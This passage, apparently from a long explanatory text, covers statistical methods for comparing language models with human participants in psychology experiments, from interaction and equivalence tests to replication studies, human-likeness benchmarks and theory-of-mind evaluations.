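The 10-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of 7.6 points, a p-value of 0.19 and a 95% interval from −5 to +25 points. Detecting people's effect with 80% power takes about 80 answers per condition, and detecting the model's takes about 140. Detecting the difference between the effects takes about 450 answers per condition from people and the same number from the model.

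Gelman's rule of thumb, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), is that an interaction takes 16 times as much data to estimate as a main effect, which is the average effect across both groups. The interaction has twice the standard error, and offsetting that takes four times the data. The other factor of four comes from assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable guess.

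### When the test finds no difference

A p-value of 0.19 is not evidence that the two effects are equal. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, but it also includes a human effect 25 points larger than the model's. If researchers counted a non-significant difference as a match, they could produce matches by collecting less data.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first sets a margin for such differences, say 10 points either way. They then test whether they can reject both a difference of +10 or more and a difference of −10 or less, which is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. In the example the interval runs from about −2 to +22, so the test fails, and the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If the model's true scores were identical to people's, at 80%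 and 60%, the researcher would need about 690 answers per condition from each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A wider margin makes equivalence easier to show, so the researcher has to choose and defend the margin before anyone sees the data.

A Bayes factor instead compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that the effects are identical, and the other that the difference between them follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The observed difference of 10 points is 1.05 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, which is practically no evidence. A much larger study that found a difference of zero, with a standard error of 2 points, would favour identical effects by about 5 to 1. The result also depends on the alternative chosen. With a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 10,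 the original data favour identical effects by 1.8 to 1, because the second hypothesis now gives more probability to large differences that didn't occur.

### Percentage points or odds?

So far people have shown the larger effect, but the comparison depends on the scale. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

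| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete wording | 80% (odds 4) | 95% (odds 19) |
| Abstract wording | 60% (odds 1.5) | 85% (odds 5.7) |
| Effect in percentage points | 20 | 10 |
| Effect in log-odds | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Abstract wording doubles people's error rate, from 20% to 40%, and triples the model's, from 5% to 15%, so by ratio the model is more sensitive to wording than people are. In percentage points the effect is larger in people, and a researcher with 450 answers per condition would probably find that difference significant. In log-odds the same data would typically show a slightly larger effect in the model, but the researcher would need nearly 6,000 answers per condition to detect that difference reliably.

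Log-odds can be better than percentages for comparing effects because percentages have a ceiling. A model that already gets 85% of abstract problems right can gain at most 15 points from concrete wording, so it could not match people's 20-point effect even if wording influenced it just as strongly. Psychologists therefore usually prefer logistic mixed models, which are regressions on the log-odds scale with terms for items and participants. Their predictions never exceed 100%, and a step from 85% to 95% counts as larger than one from 50% to 60%.

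But using log-odds also assumes something about how influences on an answer combine, and researchers can rarely tell from accuracy data alone whether that assumption is right. For instance, someone who guesses on a question with two options scores 50%, which the standard logistic model treats like any other score. Only a reversal, where concrete wording helps people and hurts the model, would remain under every reasonable change of scale. If the model scores 100% in both conditions, no change of scale can show whether the wording has no effect or a large one that the easy items conceal. The researcher then needs harder items or a finer measure than right and wrong.

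### Content effects in logical reasoning

People reason better when a problem's content agrees with what they know about the world. Psychologists have found this content effect in many tasks, which makes it a good test case. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) looked for it in people and in five language models, using newly written problems of three kinds.

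The easiest tasks were one-step inferences, built from 100 comparisons such as "puddles are smaller than seas". The logical answer to "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…" conflicts with common knowledge. The second kind of task was to judge whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its two premises. The syllogisms came in 12 clusters of four, one for each combination of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusion.

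The third was the Wason selection task, from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 could break it, but most people choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Lampinen and colleagues wrote 12 realistic rules, 12 arbitrary ones and 12 with nonsense words. Each answer had to name exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

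Lampinen and colleagues recruited 625 people in Britain and later another 360, who could earn a bonus on the Wason task. Each person answered one question from each task. The researchers tested Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. On the two harder tasks, they corrected for how probable each answer was without the question. Without this correction, several models answered that every syllogism was valid, although the direction of the content effects mostly stayed the same.

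On the one-step inferences, neither people nor any model showed a significant content effect on accuracy. However, nearly everyone answered correctly, and the estimated effect for people was a loss of 2.05 log-odds when content conflicted with logic, with a standard error of 1.61, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. The models' confidence, a finer measure, did show an effect. It was lower when the right answer violated common knowledge, and it tended to be lower on the problems that people took longer to answer.

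On the syllogisms, people and all five models were significantly more accurate when believability and logic agreed, but the size of the effect varied. Chinchilla got 75% right when they agreed and 44% when they conflicted, while the smaller PaLM 2 model got 85% and 27%. In log-odds, those effects are 1.35 and 2.76. If the estimates are independent, the difference has a p-value of about 0.04, which is somewhat too low because each model's 96 answers came from only 48 arguments.

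On the Wason task, realistic rules significantly helped people, Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The effect was only marginal in the other two models. People did badly overall. Lampinen and colleagues looked separately at the slowest 15% of people and found a significant content effect of 1.15 log-odds (standard error 0.50). The effect in faster people was 0.46 (standard error 0.39), which was not significant. As in Gelman's example, the difference between the two estimates is itself not significant (0.69, standard error 0.63), so they don't show that the content effect was larger in slow people. A separate analysis did find that people who took longer were more accurate.

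Lampinen and colleagues fitted separate regressions to people and to each model, so they did not test whether the effects differed in size. A rough comparison is possible for GPT-3.5, whose Wason effect was 3.09 log-odds (standard error 1.19), compared with 1.06 (0.51) in the first sample of people. The difference of about 2.0 has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.6, so the model's effect could be slightly smaller than people's or much larger. GPT-3.5's results also varied more from rule to rule, which tends to raise the estimated effect in a logistic mixed model.

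The models and people also made different errors. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, as in the classic studies. The models did this less often, and were more likely than people to pick a card such as F, which can't break the rule. The study is good evidence that content affected these models in the same direction as people, but much weaker evidence that it did so to the same degree or in the same way.

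All five models are now old. Current models that write out their reasoning are far better at logic, and they are likely to get nearly all short problems like these right, whatever the content. Finding no effect in their accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that content no longer influences them. Harder problems would be more informative, as would the probabilities models assign to answers, where developers make them available.

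### Replicating hundreds of experiments

Some researchers have compared models with the published literature instead of collecting new human data. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of 618 main effects and 47% of 138 interactions. According to Tsinghua SEM (2025), the researchers' business school, the journal version covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In that version, the three models reproduced 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions.

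These figures, though impressive for models that received only text, mostly measure whether an effect was significant and in the same direction as the original. Effect sizes agreed much less well. In the 2024 version, the original effect size fell within GPT-4's confidence interval for only 19% of the effects it replicated, and in the journal version the models' effects were typically two to three times as large as people's. When the original study found nothing significant, the models produced a significant result 68–83% of the time.

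Some of those original null results were probably failures to detect real effects, so not every such disagreement is the model's error. But significance is easy to get from a model, because a researcher can add runs until even a trivial difference between two prompts is significant. Models' responses also often vary less than people's. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings of a "correct-answer effect", in which a large share of a model's responses fall into one category.

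An effect can be statistically significant for a model but not for people just because the model's answers vary less. Suppose that on a seven-point scale the average answer rises by 0.2 points between conditions, for both people and a model, with 100 answers per condition. The p-value is 0.35 for people if their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but about 0.000002 for the model if its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. The model's standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is also five times as large as people's.

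Other replications also reproduce interactions less often than main effects. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, a 2024 test of published media research, reproduced 84 of 111 main effects, again 76%, but only 6 of 22 interactions. With 22 cases, the true rate could be from 13% to 48%. The paper attributes the gap partly to interactions requiring more statistical power, and human replications show a similar pattern. When a model fails to reproduce an interaction, the original finding may therefore have been fragile.

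Larger models tend to reproduce more results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 failed on six of nine experiments from operations management, while the 72-billion-parameter version reproduced seven. But these are counts of significant results, and a model's count could rise without its effects getting any closer in size to people's.

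### The same analysis for people and models

A more direct approach is to give people and models the same experiment and analyse both in the same way. Hoq and Weninger did this in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), with 522 Americans who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half the participants saw each headline with a label giving an AI system's verdict on its accuracy. For every human rating, Hoq and Weninger also gave GPT-5.2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 a description of the participant and asked for a rating.

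The labels significantly shifted the ratings of people and of all three models, so every model matches people if we only count significant effects. But after allowing for political affiliation and its interaction with the labels, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the remaining variance in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma's and 16.8% in Llama's. Some of Llama's higher figure could come from unusually uniform ratings, since the labels account for a larger share of the variance when ratings vary less for other reasons.

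People also rated headlines from their own political side 0.50 points higher than those from the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and roughly zero for Llama. The effect of the labels varied slightly with people's politics. This interaction was negligible in GPT-5.2 and too strong in Gemma and Llama. GPT-5.2 came close to people on most measures, which suggests that current models can get the size of an effect right. However, this is only one experiment with one prompt format, and Hoq and Weninger compared the effect sizes without testing whether they differed.

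*Large Language Models*, a 2024 econometric framework, concludes that anyone who wants to use simulated participants should also collect at least some answers from real people. The simulated answers can then supplement the human sample instead of replacing it.

### Correlation and agreement

A researcher can correlate people's accuracy on each item with the model's instead of comparing effects. A correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's height or slope. In the earlier table of invented scores, people score 90, 70, 50 and 30%, and model C scores 75, 65, 55 and 45%. Model C's scores correlate perfectly with people's, although they are only half as spread out. A model that scores 45, 35, 25 and 15% also has a perfect correlation with people, although its average is 30 points lower than theirs.

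The root-mean-square error, a typical distance between paired scores, is 11 points for Model C and 32 for the other model. The concordance correlation, which is lower when the scores differ in average or spread, also distinguishes them, at 0.80 and 0.33. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, the labels changed ratings by different amounts for different headlines and political groups. Across 63 such combinations, the changes in people's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the changes in GPT-5.2's and at 0.85 with those in Gemma's, even though Gemma's changes were clearly too small.

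A model's scores will also correlate with people's across a mixed set of problems if both do better on concrete ones, even if their scores are unrelated within each condition. After controlling for condition, Lampinen and colleagues still found that the models did better on the inferences and syllogisms that people got right more often. On the syllogisms, the models' accuracy was on average 5 points higher on an item that 10% more people solved. On the Wason task, the researchers found no significant relationship.

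### Calculating the noise ceiling

People's average on each item is an estimate, so even a perfect model wouldn't correlate perfectly with it. To find the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, a researcher splits the participants at random into two halves, calculates each half's average on every item, and correlates the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random splits and take the mean correlation.

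Suppose the result is 0.60. This understates the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only half the participants. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

r_full = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75

If the researcher repeated the experiment with new people, the two sets of averages should have a correlation of about 0.75, which is the reliability of the data. A perfect model would do better than a second sample of people because it would predict the true averages without sampling noise. Its expected correlation with the data is the square root of the reliability, √0.75 ≈ 0.87. A model with a correlation of 0.70 reaches about 81% of that ceiling and explains about 65% of the variance that any model could explain.

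Some researchers use r_half or r_full as the ceiling instead. With r_half, the same model's correlation of 0.70 would appear to exceed the ceiling of 0.60, so a "human-level" correlation means little unless the formula for the ceiling is also reported. The ceiling also depends on the number of participants. With four times as many, r_full would rise to 0.92 and the ceiling to 0.96, and a model that had looked nearly perfect might no longer look that way.

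On the Wason task, Lampinen and colleagues had 574 human answers to the realistic and arbitrary rules, or roughly 23 per rule. For a rule that 15% of people solve, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is probably larger than the true differences between rules of the same type. The noise ceiling (the highest correlation a model could reach with these data) must therefore have been low, so the lack of correlation between people and models on this task is weak evidence that they find different rules hard.

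## How closely do current models match people across many experiments?

Any single experiment may be one that language models do unusually well or badly on. Two comparisons from 2026 give a broader picture because each covers many models and hundreds of experiments. Their main findings seem to conflict. In one, larger and newer models fit people better, while in the other, the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes it fit people worse.

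### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on how people reason about everyday physical and social situations. Some use only text, and others use images or videos. The researchers converted each experiment into a file that software can turn into a web page for people or a prompt for a model, so both get closely matched instructions and questions. They tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with ten runs per trial.

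The R² for each experiment is the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's. It is the share of the variance in people's averages that the model's averages can account for.

| Average R² | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Human reliability is again how well one group of participants would predict another, so a perfect model could score slightly higher than this, about 0.96 on text. The gap on video is wider than it appears in the table, because only 179 of the experiments had enough individual answers to estimate reliability, and Gemini's R² on the video experiments among them is 0.23 instead of 0.43.

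R² is also a lenient measure. It has the weaknesses of any correlation, and squaring removes the sign, so Model A in the first invented table, which reversed people's order of difficulty, would get a perfect score of 1.

Gemini's fit was nearly perfect in some experiments and close to chance in others on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to do well and badly on the same experiments as Gemini, so much of the variation seems to come from the experiments rather than the choice of leading model. In one failure, participants read that Fred was asked whether his new laptop was expensive and said it cost $51. They gave about 19% probability to a price of exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini gave 100% to $51 in every run. Wu and colleagues chose this example because the models did badly on it, so it isn't typical.

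As in earlier studies, models' answers varied less than people's. Across repeated runs, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. A model can therefore match people's average answers fairly well and still fail to reproduce most of the disagreement among people.

### Is the gap real?

Unreliable human data or mistakes in converting the experiments could also produce a poor fit. To check this, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages had a mean R² of 0.84 with the original averages, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. There is a real average gap of 0.22 (95% interval about 0.08 to 0.36), but two video experiments account for more than 40% of it, and in three of the 15 experiments Gemini predicted the original answers better than the new participants did.

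Models might also differ from people because they are better at the tasks. The researchers argue against this because people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, and Gemini matched people more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. But these figures come from only the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, too few to show that Gemini and people are equally accurate. Many of the other experiments involve judgments with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so it is unclear what being better than people would mean.

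If the experiments were in the models' training data (contamination), the fit would look too good. The researchers removed identifying details from the materials of 175 experiments and asked models to name the papers. Gemini gave the exact title for 29. Its fit to people was not significantly correlated with how close its guesses were to the titles (r = 0.11, p = 0.18). This is a weak test, because each model had only one attempt and could have learned how people answer without being able to name the paper. Changing the materials is a more direct test. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier work and found that models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the drop varied by model.

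### Do larger models fit better?

Among the CogGym models whose parameters are public, larger ones match people better, with a correlation of about 0.8 between R² on text and the logarithm of model size. The versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 0.8, 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters have an R² of 0.08, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.49. Newer models also tend to be larger, but when Wu and colleagues controlled for size, release date made no significant difference on text or images and only a small one on video. On text, GPT-4o (0.52) did as well as the much newer GPT-5.2 (0.51).

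In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend across 45 models and 20 datasets of survey answers, judgments and choices. They scored how well each model predicted the percentage of people who chose each option, with 0 for treating all options as equally popular and 100 for a perfect prediction. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

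In early studies, language models that were better at predicting the next word also better predicted how long people spend reading each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how this trend reversed from around 2022, as models began to predict words that most readers can't. For example, a large model expects "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know where Presley was born. Oh and Linzen attribute the worsening fit to models' much better memory, both for their training data and for earlier parts of the text.

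### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million answers from 208,021 participants. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a given answer, including the person's earlier answers, and calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that answer under the model. The best model was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average NLL of 1.557, which is equivalent to giving every answer a probability of about 21%.

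Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families matched people more closely than post-trained versions of the same models in almost every comparison. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

Cohen's d expresses an effect in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. These effects are very small but consistent. Some answers are hard for any model to predict, which increases the standard deviation and keeps d low even when one model is reliably better.

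In the Qwen family, the gap between how closely base and instruction-tuned models match people grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newer instruction-tuned models match people worse than the older ones. These results also come from only one model family.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training also made a model's most probable answer less likely to be the one the person gave. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, because it would act like a lower temperature, which doesn't change which answer is most probable. Post-training therefore changes which answers models favour. The prompt format doesn't explain the result either, because post-trained models did even worse with the chat format that their developers intended.

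The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers suggest that base models learn people's habits and errors from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Further training on people's own answers can improve the fit, as it did for Centaur on tasks outside its training data (d = 0.28). *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a similar result for written responses, where training on text by people made models more human-like but training on people's preferences did not.

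### Does it help to describe the participant?

Many researchers tell the model whom to imitate, which is known as persona prompting. Binz and colleagues put details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, before each transcript. This changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 in Cohen's d, which is practically nothing. The details helped no more in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier answers, which may be more informative than their age or nationality.

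Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, instead gave the model people's answers from outside the experiment. They ran 19 new studies with people who had previously answered more than 500 questions, and asked a language model to predict each person's new answers from the earlier ones. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, and the correlation measures how well the model predicts who gives higher or lower answers than others.

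| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. With 500 answers, accuracy was barely higher than with no information. The correlation more than doubled but was still weak.

Other results are similarly modest. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), personas improved four models' average NLL on survey questions by 0.006 to 0.015, equivalent to raising the probability of each answer by 0.6 to 1.5%. When Hu and colleagues asked five models to predict the answers of a specific demographic group instead of the general population, scores fell by 1 to 5 points, even though they had chosen questions on which groups differ. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment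 in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites earlier work in which personas helped more when people largely agreed.

### Why both comparisons can be right

All the models in CogGym except Centaur had general post-training, so CogGym's trend with size comes almost entirely from comparing assistants with one another. Psych-201 compares assistants with their own base models. A large assistant can fit people better than a small one does and still fit them worse than its own base model.

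The two studies also measure different things. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who choose option A on four items, and the probability each of two models assigns to it.

| Item | People | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 55 | 98 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| R² (higher is better) | | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Average NLL (lower is better) | | 0.66 | 1.09 |

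The post-trained model has the better R² because its answers correlate more closely with people's. But it is far too confident, and its NLL is worse than a coin toss's (0.69).

Real models can also rank differently on different benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B, whose base version did best on Psych-201, scored 13 on SimBench as a base model and 28 after instruction tuning. The method may explain part of this difference, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, and lowered them where people disagreed most.

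Whether base or post-trained models match people better can depend on the task, even when the measure stays the same. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions by how well their predictions correlated with people's choices. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds, such as bargaining, but in only 14 of 71 on single-round games and 28 of 90 on choices between lotteries. These counts include many related models, but the same reversal occurred within the bargaining games, where post-trained models did better in the first round (61 comparisons to 32) and base models did better from the second round onwards (82 to 4).

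Shapira and colleagues think post-training pushes a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. Such predictions work well for simple choices, but less well once players bluff and retaliate. Base models may also be better at continuing a pattern of earlier moves, which would help them on Psych-201, where the transcripts are full of such patterns.

Coda-Forno and colleagues, including Binz and Schulz, concluded in 2024 that post-training on human feedback brings models closer to human behaviour. That finding and the later one from Psych-201 apply to particular models, tasks and measures. "Language models match people" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the model, its stage of training, the task and the measure. "Gemini 3.1 Pro's average answers have a mean R² of 0.59 with people's on CogGym's text experiments" is specific enough to be true, but it doesn't show how well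 the model would predict any one person's next choice.

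## Does passing a psychological test show the ability it was built to measure?

A test is valid for an ability if scores depend mainly on that ability. An eye chart is a valid test of eyesight, even though someone could pass by memorising the letters, because hardly anyone does. Psychologists establish validity with evidence about people, for instance that children begin to pass at a certain age and that those who fail tend to make the same mistake. This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to a language model, whose training data may include thousands of published versions of a test and which may fail in ways that no person does.

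Researchers have debated whether passing a test shows the ability it was built to measure most often in the case of theory of mind, the ability to track what others know and believe. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, finds that most work on theory of mind in machines has used a single kind of test, the false-belief task.

### The false-belief task

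In one version of the false-belief test, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside. What does she think is in it? The right answer is chocolate, and to give it you have to set aside what you know about the bag. In another version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Where will John look for the cat? Three-year-olds typically say the box, where the cat really is, but a few years later most children correctly say the basket. The younger children's mistake is informative because a child who makes it has followed the story but hasn't separated John's belief from the facts.

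*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 newly written tasks, 20 of each version. In the first round of results, davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, solved 90% of them.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested four slightly altered versions of each of two theory-of-mind stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Davinci-003 gave a 95% probability that she believed it was full of chocolate even when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn, and 98% when she couldn't read. In the other story, Mark moves a cat out of a basket. When asked where Mark would look for the cat, the model gave a 99% probability to the basket. It may have learned from many similar stories that characters look in the wrong place.

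Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 probably hasn't learned to multiply. However, the evidence was somewhat fragile. An earlier draft reported one more failure, which turned out to depend on an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model favoured the right answer by 58% to 36%.

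In reply, Kosinski pointed out that a few hand-picked failures don't show how common failure is, and that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Kosinski also revised the study, adding three true-belief controls to each false-belief story. In each control, a small change gives the character a correct belief. For example, Sam looks inside the bag, or a cousin tells her what it contains. A model that always answered as if the character were wrong would pass the false-belief stories but fail the controls. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to make eight, and gave two prompts for each, one about the contents and one about Sam's belief. A model had to get all 16 prompts right to solve one task.

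Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% with revised stories, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. With 40 tasks, the Wilson interval for 75% runs from 60% to 86%. Kosinski reports a narrower interval, 66% to 84%, which matches the simple formula for 80 tasks rather than 40.

The comparison with children is also loose, because researchers usually score children less strictly. The strict scoring also makes the difference between the two models look larger than it would prompt by prompt. If a model's errors were independent, it would solve 75% of tasks by getting just over 98% of prompts right, and 20% by getting about 90% right.

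### Do people pass the altered stories?

Ullman assumed that the changes wouldn't matter to people, but didn't test this on anyone. Some of the altered stories are a little odd. When the containers are transparent, John can see the cat as he walks in, but the story still ends by saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take this as a hint that John is mistaken.

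In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did poorly. This weakens the argument from Ullman's examples, since people who fail an altered story presumably still have a theory of mind. But people and models may fail for different reasons. Either might be following a familiar script or overlooking a physical detail, and Strachan and colleagues could not tell which.

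The main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people on five tests. People and all three models scored almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 matched or beat people on the tests of irony, hints and "strange stories", which involve misdirection, for example. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas. Llama 2, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people on the faux pas test.

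In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test-taker must then say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to this kind of question is always no. The GPT models usually answered that the story didn't give enough information, and only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known. GPT-4 now answered every question correctly. But "didn't know" was still always the right answer, so a model biased towards it would also get a perfect score. To control for this, they wrote six new stories, each in three versions, with a remark that implied ignorance, knowledge or neither. They gave these to the models and another 900 people.

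GPT-4's answers, like people's, shifted in the right direction whether the remark implied knowledge or ignorance. Llama 2's answers shifted towards "didn't know" when the remark implied ignorance, but didn't change significantly when it implied knowledge. A bias towards attributing ignorance probably explains at least part of Llama 2's success on the original test. Without the controls, Llama 2 would have seemed much better than GPT-4 at understanding a faux pas.

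In *Clever Hans Or Neural Theory Of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested language models on six tasks and concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities, but that these were "far from being robust". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners.

### Newer models and newer tests

Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories, and many of the controls that GPT-4 passed in Kosinski's study closely resemble those stories. Suppose a model passes every variation anyone can think of. Kosinski's original paper argued that either such a model has a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects this choice, arguing that a test can be valid for children and not for models, because we have other reasons to think that children who pass are reasoning about beliefs, and because children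 learn from far less text. Kosinski replies that children also seem to develop the ability through exposure to stories about other people's beliefs. Both points are reasonable, so the answer depends on evidence other than the score.

Language models have also succeeded on tasks well beyond the classic stories. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reviews successes on indirect requests, misdirection and beliefs about beliefs. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions about nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 performed at adult level overall and better than adults on sixth-order questions, which nest beliefs more deeply than most people ever need to consider.

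In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues recommend the approach researchers use with animals. Those researchers try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

Games are one alternative to stories, because a player has to use a belief about an opponent, not just report it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) tested 251 people and 2,099 model "agents" (repeated runs from four model families). In one game, an employee chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and predicted how its own choices would affect them.

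Over 150 rounds, GPT-5's average payoff was 0.533 on a common scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.545 for people. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), though that doesn't show that the two perform equally well. GPT-4.1 chose to work in only 5% of rounds and earned much less than people. When a changed prompt required GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice first, its payoff was not significantly different from people's. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could have reached a different conclusion about GPT-4.1 depending on which one it was.

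In rock-paper-scissors, people did slightly worse against more sophisticated opponents, while GPT-5 did better against them and earned more than people overall. However, Sohail and colleagues gave the models a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory. GPT-5's advantage may have come partly from better information about the opponent's past moves. Giving people the same record would help test this.

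Another possibility is that models solve false-belief stories with an ability that isn't specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a group of attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, that track when a representation no longer matches the world. The same pattern appeared for outdated photographs. If someone photographs a cat in a basket and then moves it to a box, the photograph still shows the basket, and no one's mind is involved. The pattern also appeared in tasks that didn't use natural language. The model may use additional processes for beliefs, but a correct answer to a false-belief story doesn't show that it does.

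### Answers from the training data

A model can pass a test by recall if the test was in its training data. When developers publish that data, researchers can search it for the test. Otherwise, they can ask the model to name the test's source or to complete a published item word for word. Comparing the model's scores on published and new items is more direct, because it tests whether exposure changed the result. People need to take both sets too, to show whether the new items are easier or harder.

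Strachan and colleagues compared scores on published and newly written items for four of their five tests. On the faux pas test, GPT-3.5 did worse on the new items, although people found them slightly easier. Memorizing the published items would produce this pattern, but GPT-3.5 failed nearly all of those too, so memory is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on that test. On the hinting test, both Llama 2 and people did better on the new items, which were probably easier. These results give little sign that models passed by recalling exact texts. The models could still have learned the general structure of the tests, because the new items followed the same logic as the old ones.

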